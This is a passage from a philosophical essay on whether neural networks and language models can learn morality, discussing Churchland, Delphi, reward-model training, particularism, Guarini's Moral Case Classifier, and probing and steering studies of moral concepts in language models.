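Churchland's argument from shared mechanisms is the weakest part of his case. People learned astrology with the same brain mechanisms they used to learn astronomy, and some people learned both. Churchland himself mentions that Johannes Kepler cast horoscopes. Astrology also had teachers, texts and a long written record, but it lacked a way for bad predictions to count against it. The argument therefore depends on whether morality has an error signal like that of science, and it does only partly. Famine and civil war count as failures under almost any morality. But a plantation owner and the people he enslaved experienced the same collective life, and he could read his profits as a sign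 that the system worked. To say that he misread the experience, we need the moral principle that the suffering of the enslaved counted as much as his income, and the experience alone did not supply that principle.

Flanagan's description has trouble too, because norms can fit their surroundings better and better without any overall direction, much as cave fish lose their eyes. Some changes in norms do look directionless. For example, rules about thrift may loosen when food becomes cheap and tighten when it becomes expensive again. But "meander" is a poor word for a change if people who have lived under both arrangements refuse to go back, even after the conditions that prompted the change have passed. This test doesn't require a view about ultimate moral truth, and its result could differ from norm to norm. It does depend on whose refusal counts, so it reduces the need for a moral standard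 without removing it.

The two positions may be closer than the dispute suggests. Flanagan's later work with Sarkissian and Wong warns against judging a practice by whether a community seems healthy here and now. They write that slavery, racism and sexism can go unnoticed for some time while they keep people from flourishing and eventually poison human relations. A community that can discover this about itself can learn. Flanagan still rejects the idea that all communities would end up in the same place.

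### Recommendations and explanations

The feminist philosopher Virginia Held thinks the whole enterprise has the wrong aim. Ward quotes her claim that "in ethics we seek recommendations rather than explanations". She holds that science cannot fully explain human experience, and that a person deciding what to do doesn't want a forecast of her own decision. Her essay appeared in a 1996 collection on ethics and cognitive science. Yee (1996), in *Mind and Morals*, a review of the book, quotes her verdict that "cognitive science has rather little to offer ethics". Yee treats the verdict with open irony and thinks the collection as a whole shows how much moral philosophy needs science.

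Held is right that explaining a decision does not show whether it was correct. An engineer who traces the robot's decision through every layer of the network has not told the daughter whether it should have kept quiet. But an explanation can take away support that a verdict seemed to have, which is more than Held allows. Suppose the engineer finds that the robot kept quiet because its training examples contained only healthy young people, for whom a missed tablet was never dangerous. The daughter now has a good reason to stop trusting the verdict. She does not yet have a reason to believe the opposite one, because a badly trained robot can be right by luck, and the explanation does not give her a standard for judging what the robot should have done.

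Moral advice also contains factual assumptions. Flanagan and colleagues list several from the history of ethics that psychologists could test, such as the claim that anyone who really has one virtue has all the others. Someone who believes this will expect an honest accountant to be kind, and may recommend him to run a children's home. If the claim is false, the recommendation is bad, and moral reflection alone would not reveal that.

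### Ward's pragmatist repair

Ward tries to close the gap between explaining and recommending by changing how we judge knowledge. He argues that the gap looks unbridgeable because philosophers judge beliefs about the world by whether they are true and decisions by whether they are good. Churchland has already given up truth as the standard for beliefs. If knowledge is skill, we judge it by how well it works, and science and ethics are both practical inquiries that aim to get people out of difficulties. Ward follows John Dewey, who said we know that some methods of inquiry are better than others in the same way we know this about methods of surgery or farming.

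On this account, a moral learner learns to find her way through "social space", Churchland's term for the offices, practices and prohibitions of her community. What counts as good navigation depends on the situation. In an example Ward borrows from the philosopher Mark Johnson, breaking a promise to one's spouse is very different from breaking a promise to an officer of a dictatorial police state. Ward insists that "good" here refers to nothing unnatural. Biologists say that a plant flourishes, and a species that demands more than its environment can bear suffers for it. In network terms, the best navigation comes from weights that "tend to minimize the error messages".

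This could make morality whatever a society happens to reward. Ward has two replies. One is that the natural world constrains social arrangements. Air pollution in Los Angeles between 1940 and 1960, for example, forced businesses, private organisations and several levels of government to change how they dealt with one another. The other is that societies contain many competing stories about how to live, so anyone who grows up in one absorbs some criticism of its norms along with the norms themselves. Flanagan had defined "mere" socialisation as the kind that nobody views critically and that has no means of correction. Ward thinks that human societies almost always have such means, and that those that stop considering rival views will eventually fail.

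The Los Angeles case supports his view well, but it is persuasive because nearly everyone minds breathing smoke. Similarly, people can rank methods of surgery because they agree that the patient should live, and Dewey's comparison doesn't show what to do when people dispute the aim itself. The term "error messages" hides the same problem, since a police state can reduce the number of complaints by arresting those who complain. Ward would say that such a state will face trouble later. That may be true, but some cruel arrangements lasted for centuries, and Roman slavery was no less wrong while it was stable. The problem is clearer in a trained network, which minimises error messages whether its labels are good or bad.

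Even so, Ward's view is a useful addition to Churchland's account because it gives a reason to prefer some training signals to others. He locates the standard in a process of criticism that never ends, so a signal that the people affected can challenge is better than one they can't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Epistemology* similarly finds pragmatic naturalism, the wider family of views, less open to the charge of conservatism than its rivals because it draws on cases in which people transformed the moral status quo. But it also notes that knowing how to settle problems together may not amount to knowing a moral truth.

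### Casebeer's appeal to biological function

Casebeer looks to biology for a firmer standard than continuing criticism. A heart's function is to pump blood, and a heart that doesn't pump is defective whatever anybody thinks of it. Biologists can explain such functions without appealing to mysterious purposes. Casebeer adopts what he calls a modern-history theory, in which a trait's function is roughly the effect that explains why natural selection has kept it in the recent past. He proposes that moral claims are claims about the proper functioning of human beings. In his view, some functional facts settle a moral question completely, others only limit the options, and in a small share of decisions no function is at stake and people are morally free to choose.

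Casebeer first has to answer G. E. Moore's open question argument. Moore observed that whatever natural property someone proposes as the definition of goodness, we can sensibly ask whether a thing with that property is good. He concluded that the property and goodness can't be the same. Casebeer replies that the argument needs a sharp line between truths of meaning and truths of fact, which the philosopher W. V. O. Quine had attacked. The objection to Moore also works without Quine, since for most of history people could sensibly ask whether water was H₂O, even though it always was. Casebeer then claims that moral conclusions follow deductively from non-moral premises once the right theory connects the two. But those conclusions then depend on that theory, and Moore's question becomes whether it is the right one.

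According to Casebeer, our recent evolutionary functions support deep friendship, telling the truth, relieving the suffering of others, liberal and democratic institutions, and some variety in experiments in living. This looks like a list that a humane philosopher would have written without consulting any biology. Natural selection has plausibly also favoured deceiving rivals, preferring one's own relatives and hostility to outsiders. Casebeer distinguishes near functions from distant ones, and might use the distinction to discount some of these. But if the distinction removes only the functions we dislike, then our dislike, rather than biology, is the reason for excluding them.

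In a direct response to Casebeer, Flanagan and colleagues agree that morality has a function and that human nature limits the ways of fulfilling it, but they argue that many options remain. They compare a Confucian community, which puts social harmony first, with one that puts individual autonomy first. Each can meet its members' needs, and each works partly by excluding the other's priorities, because a morality that permitted everything would give no guidance. Knowing the function of morality therefore can't settle which priority is correct. A developer who wanted one set of labels for care robots in both communities couldn't use biology to decide whether the robot should tell the daughter.

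Casebeer's theory has an odd implication when applied to the robot itself. A trained network also has a selection history, since training kept the weights that earned a high score. If a thing's function is whatever explains why selection kept it, the robot functions properly when it earns a high score from its trainer, and the training signal is right by definition. Casebeer could avoid this by holding the robot to the functions of the people it serves, but he would then need to know whether their needs or their ratings set the standard when the two conflict.

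### Delphi

*Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021; journal version 2025) introduced Delphi, a language model that takes a short description of an act and returns a verdict. The team, from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, started with a model that had already learned to answer commonsense questions and trained it on the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million human judgements about everyday situations. Delphi's verdicts can be very sensitive to detail. It calls killing a bear wrong, killing a bear to save a child okay, and killing a bear to please a child wrong. It accepts throwing a ball, but calls throwing a metal ball dangerous and throwing a meatball rude.

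On examples from the bank that were not used in its training, Delphi gave the correct judgement 92.8% of the time, against 60.2% for GPT-3, a general language model from 2020. "Correct" here means in agreement with the people who supplied the judgements. Because the test examples came from the same sources as the training examples, the 92.8% figure is only weak evidence of how Delphi would judge kinds of situations that those sources leave out, and the sonar network showed how much such gaps can matter. The comparison with GPT-3 does not show how Delphi compares with language models that have since had extensive further training.

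*A Word on Machine Ethics* (Talat, Blix and colleagues, 2021) examines where the judgements in the bank came from. The bank combines five existing datasets. All five drew at least some of their material from Reddit, and three took much or all of it from a forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a quarrel. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, provided judgements. Where the datasets include the workers' demographics, the workers are overwhelmingly white and based in the United States. Three workers judged whether each answer in Delphi's own words was acceptable, and the majority view was used. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the judgements mainly reflect English-speaking cultures in the twenty-first-century United States, and they report pervasive biases and inconsistencies in Delphi's verdicts.

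Many of the labels are not moral judgements. Talat and colleagues cite Delphi's verdicts that it is bad to drink soy milk if you are allergic to soy, which is health advice, and that you shouldn't drink coffee if you're Mormon, which is a religious rule. A training signal that uses one word for all of these does not teach a network to distinguish them. Short texts also leave out context that could change people's judgements. Talat and colleagues mention an experiment in which people resolved moral dilemmas differently when they acted them out in virtual reality than when they read about them.

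Their deeper criticism would apply even to a perfect sample. Suppose that 70% of the labels for some act are "right" and 30% are "wrong". With the loss used in the surgery example, the average loss for this act is −0.7 ln y − 0.3 ln(1 − y), where y is now the probability that the model gives to "right". This loss is lowest when y is 0.7, so training can at best teach the model how opinion is divided. Using the majority vote of three people as the label makes that estimate less accurate, because most of a random group of three from this population will choose "right" with probability 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3, or about 78%. If the program then prints only the likelier verdict, its output omits the minority view.

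Talat and colleagues argue that ethics is a continuing process of debate and dissent that no average of present opinion can replace. They also reject the claim that Delphi merely describes what people think, because calling an act wrong is a claim about how people ought to behave. A good description of what people think should include conflicting opinions, but a single set of prescriptions can't include them without contradicting itself.

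This last argument depends on how people use the output. A program that printed "about 70% of these workers would call this right" would be purely descriptive, and a historian might find it valuable. But Jiang and colleagues themselves describe later projects that use Delphi to steer other systems, for instance by training agents in text-based games to respect social norms. In those projects the poll becomes a prescription. *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022), a study of Delphi's moral principles, expresses doubt that reporting percentages would help in such cases, since knowing that 70% of people approve of an act doesn't settle what a machine should do. The machine could still use the percentage to decide when to ask somebody, but not to decide what to do if nobody answered. A 70 to 30 split also calls for more caution when it concerns a patient's consent than when it concerns table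 manners.

Jiang and colleagues defend the project in the version of their paper that takes account of this later work. First, they point out that AI systems already make decisions with moral consequences, from screening job applications to driving cars, too fast and too often for regulation and human supervision to catch everything. They argue that a model with a flawed moral sense is better than one with none. They also present Delphi as only half of an ethical system. In 1951, the philosopher John Rawls proposed building ethics up from the considered judgements of many people, and in 1971 he added principles of justice that can overrule widely held beliefs. He used the term "reflective equilibrium" for adjusting judgements and principles until they fit together. Delphi is meant to supply the judgements, and the principles are meant to come from elsewhere.

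The appeal to Rawls concedes the main point to the critics, because it accepts that popular judgements need correction from outside. It also departs in tone from the first version, which, as Talat and colleagues quote it, called applying such theoretical guidelines to complex real-life situations "arbitrary and simplistic". Reflective equilibrium has itself been criticised for tending to be morally conservative, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. If a model of this kind had learned from the printed opinions of a slave-owning society, its judgements would have weighed heavily against the abolitionists. Progress of the kind Churchland describes requires a community that keeps revising its prototypes, but a dataset doesn't change after it has been collected.

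The argument from necessity is better, but it only supports having some safeguard, and someone must be accountable for that safeguard. Talat and colleagues stress that Delphi can't be held responsible for its verdicts. If a hiring program rejects an applicant on the advice of such a model, she needs to be able to challenge a person, and telling her that most of the crowdworkers agreed is a poor answer.

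### Ratings, written principles and feedback from other models

Developers of current language models rarely train them on a bank of verdicts alone. The models first learn to predict text, and in doing so they pick up the moral opinions of everyone who wrote it, in proportion to how much each person wrote. In a common form of further training, a person then compares two answers to the same question and picks the better one. A second network, called a reward model, learns from many such choices to give each answer a score, r. Developers usually assume that raters prefer answer A to answer B with probability s(r_A − r_B), where s is the logistic function. If 70% of raters prefer A, the gap between the scores is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85.

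Further training then adjusts the language model so that its answers earn higher scores, usually with a penalty for straying too far from its earlier behaviour. In the standard version, training that runs to completion multiplies the odds of A over B by e^(0.85/β), where β sets the strength of the penalty. If the model began by giving the two answers equally often, then with β at 1 it ends up giving A 70% of the time, which matches the raters. With β at 0.1 the odds rise to nearly 4,800 to 1, so the model almost always gives A, although only a modest majority of the raters preferred it. How often the model gives the minority's answer therefore depends partly on β, which engineers may have chosen for reasons unrelated to ethics.

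Ratings also reward something slightly different from what Delphi's labels reward. A rater picks the answer that seems better to her, and she may be responding to its tone, its confidence or its agreement with her own opinion. If the care robot's user rates its replies, she will probably prefer the one that promises not to call her daughter. For mathematics and computer code, developers can avoid this problem by having a program check the answer, much as a sonar classification can be checked against whether the object is really a mine, but no program can check in the same way whether the robot should have made the call.

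Written principles offer a way to overrule the raters. Developers can write down that the model should protect people's privacy and should warn someone when a life is in danger, and then have a model judge answers against the text. This resembles the half of Rawls's method that Delphi lacked, and it has the advantage that outsiders can read the principles and object to them. But the text does not apply itself. Whoever judges the answers must decide whether a skipped tablet counts as danger to life, and if the judge is a model, it decides with weights that earlier writers and raters shaped. The authors of the principles therefore share control with people who never saw them. (Whether a network learns more from stated reasons than from bare verdicts is a separate matter, which bears on how to build such systems.)

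Feedback from other models is cheap and can cover far more cases than people could rate, but it can also leave errors uncorrected. If the surgery network had been trained on the output of a second network with the same uncorrected weights, the target for the deceived patient's operation would have been "not wrong", and the loss would again have been negligible. Two models that learned from similar text and similar raters may also make the same mistakes, and their agreement is then no evidence that either is right. Only a signal from outside the pair, such as a complaint from the patient, could reveal the mistake.

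Companies choose the raters, write their instructions and draft the principles, so a model's values depend on a fairly small number of people as well as on its large body of training text. Ward's account suggests judging this arrangement by whether people affected by the model's verdicts can get the targets changed, as well as by the number and nationalities of the raters, which also mattered for Delphi. A patient in a care home may never have rated an answer or read a principle, but she is the person most likely to notice when the robot has learned the wrong thing.

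## Whether trained weights contain moral principles

A trainer may have principles in mind when she sets the targets, but the network receives only the targets. Something like her principles could still form in the weights as the network learns. Churchland doubts that this happens in people, and *Rules* gives his reasons.

### Churchland's case against stored rules

Churchland points out that rules in the literal sense need a language to express them, and that other social animals keep order in their groups without one. An adult chimpanzee will scold a juvenile that steals food from an infant, and will even give the food back. He also describes a relative, Aunt Betty, whose stroke destroyed the parts of her brain that handle language. She could no longer form or understand any sentence, including one that states a rule, but she still drove, shopped and cooked, comforted tearful children,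 and shared out small pastries fairly.

Aunt Betty had spoken for decades before her stroke, so her case is better evidence about how people use moral knowledge than about how they acquire it. The argument also excludes only rules stated in words. A pocket calculator follows the rules of arithmetic without understanding any sentences.

Churchland also argues from skill. A basketball player can tell a novice to pass to whichever teammate has the best chance of scoring, but this doesn't help the novice recognise that teammate or get the ball to him, and Churchland doubts that 10,000 further rules would. He thinks the same is true of morality. Lynn Westmoreland, a congressman, defended the Ten Commandments on a television comedy show as the foundation of morality but could name only three of them. Churchland still considers him a decent man, so his decency can't come from consulting the list.

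That seems right, but people can act in line with a principle without consulting it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) distinguishes standards, which explain why acts are right or wrong, from guides, which people use when deciding. "Buy low and sell high" explains what success on the stock market is but is useless as advice to an investor. Churchland's examples are evidence that people seldom use moral guides, but good conduct could still fit a standard that nobody has in mind.

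Churchland's remaining argument, which he also makes about chess, is that nerve cells are too slow to search through thousands of rules. This argument works only if the brain checks its rules one after another. But his own sketch of a network that reads emotions from faces has 4,096 input cells and 80 cells in its middle layer, and all the connections between them work at once. If each middle cell responded to the conditions of a different rule, the network would check 80 rules in the time it takes to check one. The slowness of nerve cells therefore counts only against searching through rules one at a time.

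Churchland thinks that even open moral argument is less about rules than it seems. In the dispute over abortion, each side cites a right, but he says the real disagreement is over whether an early fetus is a person. Yet that question matters so much only because both sides accept that innocent persons have a right to life. Answering it wouldn't end the dispute, either. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson granted for the sake of argument that the fetus is a person. She then imagined a woman whom kidnappers have connected to a violinist who will die without the use of her kidneys for nine months. Thomson argued that if this woman may disconnect herself, a woman who is pregnant through rape may have an abortion. People who agree on who counts as a person can still disagree about that argument, because they disagree about what the right to life requires.

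### Whether anything learnable must have a pattern

Among moral philosophers, generalists hold that morality is best understood through principles, and particularists deny it. W. D. Ross took a position between them in 1930, holding that certain features of an act, such as its being an act of gratitude, always count in its favour, but that no exceptionless principle settles what to do when such features conflict. Jonathan Dancy, the most radical of the particularists, rejects even Ross's claim that some features always count in an act's favour. On his view, called holism about reasons, a feature that counts for an act in one case may count against it in another or not count at all. For example, the fact that a remark would be funny may be a reason to make it, a reason to keep quiet, or neither.

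If features behave like this, it is hard to see how anyone could learn right from wrong. Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith make this argument in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (first published in 2000). They start from the way descriptive information changes moral judgements. We hear that someone broke a promise and think she acted wrongly, change our minds when we hear that it saved a life, and change them back when we hear that many more people died as a result. *Shapelessness and predication supervenience* (Tsu 2012) sets out the rest of their argument in order to resist it. People learn a word such as "right" from a limited number of examples and then apply it to new cases. Jackson and his colleagues argue that people could do this only if the examples had something in common for them to pick up, even if that was only having one or another of several features.

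Dancy (1999), in *Can a Particularist Learn the Difference Between Right and Wrong?*, replies that learning from examples doesn't require the kind of similarity that only a generalist can accept. He suggests that artificial neural networks might show how such learning works. The rules a network follows are formulas for its activity and for changing its weights, and none of them is about promises or lives.

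Dancy also appeals to Rosch's prototypes, which would explain why people take longer to recognise a penguin as a bird than to recognise a robin as one. If people learn concepts from typical features, they don't need a feature common to every case. But everything people recognise as a bird shares the feature of being closer to the bird prototype than to any other, so a prototype seems to be a kind of pattern, not an alternative to patterns. Tsu reports another objection, from the philosopher Jay Garfield, that a pattern too complicated to state would be too complicated to learn. The sonar network is a counterexample, because it learned to separate mines from rocks although nobody could tell it how.

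The cases that a trained network classifies as wrong always share some pattern. Its fixed weights turn each description into an output, and all of these cases push that output past a threshold. Particularists can reasonably deny that this shared property is a moral principle. Both sides already agree that a complete table matching natural facts to moral verdicts would not be one, because it would be full of irrelevant detail and would explain nothing. They still disagree about whether the weights contain a pattern simple and meaningful enough to explain the verdicts.

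Connections as such favour neither answer. Suppose a network with two hidden units, a and b, takes in whether a remark is funny and whether the speaker is at a funeral, and gives an output y for how welcome the remark is:

a = s(10·funny − 10·funeral − 5)

b = s(10·funny + 10·funeral − 15)

y = s(5a − 5b)

Funniness raises y from 0.51 to 0.99 away from funerals and lowers it from 0.49 to 0.01 at a funeral. The same feature can therefore count in opposite directions depending on the setting, as Dancy says. But the sentence "funny remarks are welcome except at funerals" still describes the network accurately. Generalists likewise argue that moral reasons can change direction from case to case in a regular way. Dancy answers that principles would then be "cosmic accidents". They need not be accidents in a network, because training on a limited number of examples puts some pressure on it to reuse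 what it has learned. Finding out which patterns a particular network has reused requires examining that network.

Tsu describes another reply to Jackson and his colleagues, which draws on the philosopher John McDowell. On this view, the acts we call wrong may have nothing in common except the way people with a shared form of life respond to them. In Tsu's example, an elderly man puts on colourful clothes and dances for his aged parents. A Chinese observer sees filial piety, while a foreigner could watch him dance many times without understanding why. Graff (2024), in *Moral sensitivity and the limits of artificial moral agents*, applies this idea to machines. He argues that people need a shared form of life to learn properly from moral examples, and concludes that artificial agents are unlikely to become fully competent, though they may manage in restricted areas of public morality. However,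 the dancing son is a stock figure in Chinese writing, so a language model could learn from text alone that his dance is an act of piety. Graff would need cases that nobody has written about to support his argument, because there the model would have to extend the concept as a member of the community would.

### The Moral Case Classifier

Guarini tested Dancy's suggestion by building a network and looking inside it. His Moral Case Classifier, which he examined in a detailed 2013 study, classifies cases in which Jack or Jill kills the other or allows the other to die. A case may also include any of six motives, such as revenge or self-defence, and eight consequences, such as saving many innocent lives. Each name, action, motive and consequence has its own pattern of numbers across eight input units, and the network receives these patterns one at a time.

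The inputs feed 24 hidden units, which feed a single output unit. After each phrase, the network copies the hidden activity to 24 context units, which pass it back to the hidden units along with the next phrase. The context units serve as a working memory, so by the end of a case the hidden units represent the whole case. The target output is 1 for a permissible act and −1 for an impermissible one. Guarini used 59 cases for training and 267 for testing, and could not train the network reliably with fewer than 24 hidden units.

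He trained networks in two ways. In straight training, the target stays at 0 until the network has received the entire case. In subcase training, the network also gets targets for the part it has received so far, such as one after the motive and another after the consequence. Subcase training was always faster, and it succeeded with some networks that straight training could not train at all. A likely reason is that a single error at the end of a long case doesn't show which phrase caused it, and the calculation has to trace it back through every earlier step. With subcases, the network gets an error close to the phrase that matters. It also gets pairs of cases that differ by one phrase, and the surgery network could not separate the lie from the operation without such pairs.

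All of Guarini's later results come from subcase training, which matters for the dispute about principles. A network that receives a target before and after a phrase in effect learns what difference the phrase makes. If its weights turn out to treat phrases as separate contributions, this training may be part of the reason.

### How Guarini examined the hidden units

Nobody can picture an activation space of 24 dimensions, so Guarini used principal component analysis. This method rotates the axes so that the first lies along the direction in which the cases differ most, the second along the direction of greatest remaining difference, and so on. He then drew each of the 326 cases as a coloured cone whose position, height, width, tilt and colours showed the case's values on the first 14 new axes.

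The first axis separated permissible from impermissible cases neatly. Killing, revenge and the suffering of many innocents generally moved a case towards the impermissible end, while self-defence, relief from extreme suffering and freedom from an imposed burden moved it the other way. The fifth axis grouped the permissible cases by their content. Cases that involved freedom from a burden or saving many innocent people scored high on it, and cases with both scored higher still. Guarini never gave the network information about which cases were alike, so it formed these groupings as a by-product of learning to classify.

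He measured how close a case lay to each group using Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for the group's spread. For a case at point x and a group with mean m, the distance is √((x − m)ᵀS⁻¹(x − m)), where S is the covariance matrix, which describes the group's spread in every direction. Along a single axis, this is the ordinary distance divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose the permissible cases centre on 0 with a standard deviation of 4, and the impermissible cases centre on 10 with a standard deviation of 1. A case at 6 is 4 units from the impermissible centre and 6 from the permissible one, but its Mahalanobis distances are 4 and 1.5, so by that measure it is closer to the permissible group.

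### Killing to escape an imposed burden

The most interesting case came from Thomson's violinist argument. Guarini trained the network to classify allowing someone to die to escape an imposed burden, as in the violinist's situation, as permissible, and killing for the same end as impermissible. There were four training cases and 33 test cases of each kind, and the network classified every test case the same way as the training cases it resembled. But when Guarini measured the position of one case of killing to escape a burden among the hidden units, it was closer to the permissible cases than to the impermissible ones, even though the network had classified it as impermissible.

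Guarini explains this with contributory standards, principles on which a feature counts for or against an act, although other features may outweigh it. A strong version fixes both the direction and the amount by which a feature counts. He relies on a weak version, which fixes only the direction. He suggests that in the hidden units, killing counts against the act, freedom from the burden counts for it, and freedom weighs more. The weights leading to the output keep both directions but change the amounts, so that killing weighs more. With invented numbers, killing might count −2 and freedom +3 in the hidden units, totaling +1, but −4 and +3 at the output, totaling −1.

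He tested the two features separately. The network called a bare "Jack kills Jill" impermissible, though it had never trained on that case. He then replaced the action with a pattern that was not in its training data, so that Jill did something unspecified to Jack and became free of a burden. The network called this permissible. The second result is hard to interpret on its own, because a network that answered "permissible" whenever killing was absent would give the same answer.

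The mismatch also has a simpler explanation. If the output unit in the one-axis example above classifies every case beyond 5 as impermissible, the case at 6 gets that verdict even though it is nearer, by Mahalanobis distance, to the permissible group. This can happen without anything being weighed twice, because the permissible group is more spread out and the output unit's cutoff doesn't adjust for spread. Guarini rules out distortion from unequal numbers of burden cases with each verdict, but groups of equal size can still differ in spread. He accepts that another measure might give different similarities and says that his main point doesn't depend on this one. His better evidence, the steady movement of cases along the first axis as features are added, doesn't require Mahalanobis distance.

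### Contributions or indivisible wholes

A holist could say that killing-to-escape-a-burden affects the verdict as a single unit, and that its parts contribute nothing of their own in that combination. Guarini calls this ultra holism and objects that it leaves the arrangement of the cases unexplained. If the parts of a case contributed nothing, adding freedom from a burden should not reliably move it towards the permissible end. There would also be no reason for a case to resemble one case more than another. All of them might as well be equally far apart, like the corners of an equilateral triangle, and a network would have no basis for classifying a new case.

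Extreme holism is less drastic. It allows features to count for or against an act within a particular case, but gives them no usual direction outside it. Guarini objects that a learner would then have to store the verdict on every case separately and could not deal with new ones, but this goes too far. When a hall light has a switch at each end, neither switch has a usual direction, since moving it up turns the light on or off depending on the other. Yet anyone who understands the arrangement can predict all four combinations. A learner needs some regularity, as Jackson and his colleagues said, but it need not consist of features that each have a usual direction.

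Dancy himself holds a more moderate view, on which a feature can have a default direction that other features may reverse or cancel. He says that we can recognize a default because only departures from it need explaining. Guarini responds with a case in which a large man is stuck in the only exit of a cave, with many people trapped behind him. In one version they can save themselves only by killing him, in another only by wounding him gravely, and in a third by asking him to make a little effort. Guarini argues that the killing is morally much more like the wounding than like the request. If the need to save lives cancelled the usual force of killing, the killing would be much like the request. So the fact that the act is a killing still counts against it, even for those who think it permissible. Some people need persuading of this, so Guarini concludes that a default can need explaining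 too.

The cave example is a good argument about killing, but Dancy's position requires only that some features change direction, and Guarini allows for several kinds of dependence on context. A promise may stop counting when it becomes impossible to keep. Other features change only how much something counts. Detailed planning makes a bank robber's killings worse, but in a just war it may make killing less bad by keeping it under control. Guarini requires the conditions under which a feature counts in its direction to be surveyable, meaning short enough for someone to use as a premise. His earlier *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition* (2010) treats surveyable contributory standards as attempts to describe how cases resemble one another.

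The standards in the Moral Case Classifier are implicit. The network contains no written rule that killing counts against an act, and no second process that could read such a rule. The philosophers Terry Horgan and Mark Timmons have a related idea, that a mind can possess principles without representing them. Guarini also describes a possibility between the two traditional positions, in which a network has strong general tendencies but too many exceptions to them for anyone to list. Mathematics could describe these tendencies, and the network could not have learned without them. Guarini doesn't claim this possibility holds for his own network, which has only 57 units.

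So small a network also depends heavily on the person who describes the cases. If it learned that Jack raped Jill and that Huey enslaved Dewey, it would find no common feature in the two descriptions, though both acts violate someone's autonomy. Guarini replies that a separate system could extract such features and pass them on, but admits that the network would then need further training on cases that mention autonomy, and that this may be too slow to match the way a new concept can suddenly change how a person sees things. He has a more complete answer to the psychologists Arthur Markman and Dedre Gentner, who object that a single distance hides the respects in which two cases are alike. The separate axes preserve many of those respects. Distance is also the same in both directions, whereas an argument from the violinist to abortion differs from an argument from abortion to the violinist.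 Guarini suggests that the direction comes from the people arguing, who have to start from a case on which they agree. (A mismatch between a case's position and its verdict might also give someone a reason to reconsider, which is a matter of deliberation.)

### Moral concepts inside language models

A language model has to find features such as autonomy in text on its own, so it isn't limited by someone's list of phrases, as Guarini's network was. Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, looked for such features in 14 models with 7 billion to 70 billion weights. They report that Karami and colleagues had already shown in 2025 that Moral Foundations Theory's categories could be read from hidden activity, particularly in the middle layers. Yu and colleagues wanted to know how the categories were arranged and whether they affected the models' behavior.

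The researchers gave each model short scenarios that illustrated one of five categories: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. For each scenario, they recorded every layer's activity at the last token. They then averaged the activity for one category, such as care, and subtracted the average for a contrasting set. The difference is a direction in activation space along which the model's activity tends to move when care is at stake. One of the contrasting sets described breaches of social convention, so the method could separate moral wrongs from bad manners, which Delphi's labels had not distinguished.

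A direction built from tidy scenarios might reflect only how the scenarios were worded. Yu and colleagues therefore gave the models Reddit posts that people had already sorted by moral category, without showing them the labels, and measured how far the model's activity for each post lay along each direction. The models separated the categories in agreement with the human labels. Models trained only to predict text already had this arrangement, and later training changed parts of it. Yu and colleagues take the separation as support for theories that morality has several distinct concerns, against theories that reduce it to harm. The support is fairly weak because people write about sacrilege and unequal pay in different words, so a model of text would separate the two even if a single concern lay behind both.

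Yu and colleagues also looked for smaller components using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild a model's activity from a few active features out of a very large set. They selected the features closest to each moral direction and checked which passages in samples of 50,000 web documents activated them most strongly. Some of these features had clear links to particular categories.

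*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* bears more directly on the dispute between Guarini and the holists, because it covers conflicts. It compares directions by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are at right angles. The directions for six moral categories had an average cosine of 0.26 (about 75 degrees), while those for a matched set of non-moral concepts had an average of 0.013, which is almost a right angle. The moral categories therefore have something in common but do not merge into a single signal of moral content. The study does not rule out that they share emotional charge rather than morality.

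The study then used 300 short dilemmas, twenty for each pair of categories. In one that sets care against authority, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following the protocol would prolong his agony. New probes distinguished each type of dilemma from neutral text with an average accuracy of 94.2%. If the model represented a dilemma simply as a combination of its two categories, the direction for care against authority would lie in the plane containing the care and authority directions. The dilemma directions overlapped 2.7 times as much with the plane of their own two categories as with the plane of a mismatched pair, but they lay mostly outside it. Directions for dilemmas that shared a category were also somewhat closer to each other than directions for dilemmas that did not (average cosines of 0.273 and 0.196).

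The part inside the plane can't simply be counted as support for Guarini and the part outside it as support for Dancy, even though the study describes the larger part as specific to the conflict. A probe trained on a few dozen sentences in a space of 2,048 dimensions finds a noisy direction, and most of the noise falls outside any given plane. Subject matter could also add to the part outside the plane, if dilemmas about care and authority often take place in hospitals. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, generated both the dilemmas and most of the simpler examples, so some of the structure may come from how that model writes. Most importantly, these directions separate moral text from neutral text, not permissible acts from impermissible ones as the first axis of Guarini's network did, so they can't show which way care or authority counts in a verdict.

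Finding a moral feature can show that a model distinguishes betrayal from unfairness, which is evidence that the model has the concepts a moral principle would need. The main limit is that such a finding does not show that the model connects these concepts to verdicts, as a principle does.

Steering experiments test for such a connection. Researchers add a direction v to the model's activity h as it runs, so that h becomes h + αv, where α sets how much of v is added. If the answers change, the direction can affect them. When Yu and colleagues did this with their moral directions, and with groups of the smaller features, the models' judgements shifted in predictable ways, which is better evidence of a connection than a probe can give.

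But successfully steering a model along a direction doesn't show what that direction represents. *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (2026) used three models with 7 to 9 billion weights and built 48 directions for each. Half were meant to produce Kantian reasoning, which judges an act by the rule it follows, and half utilitarian reasoning, which judges it by the welfare it produces. The study compared them with random directions on dilemmas not used to build them. The Kantian and utilitarian directions turned out to be interchangeable. If a Kantian direction affects the answers in the same way as a utilitarian one, that effect can't be evidence that the direction contains Kant's principle.

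The choice of measurement also matters. *Where Paths Split* (2026) locates points inside a model where an intervention can shift it towards deontology or utilitarianism, and states that these are choices of perspective, not verdicts of right and wrong. It measures the effect by the probability that the model's next word is "deontological" or "utilitarian", partly because even human readers find it hard to judge how utilitarian free text is. But a model could become more likely to produce either label without reasoning any differently about the case.

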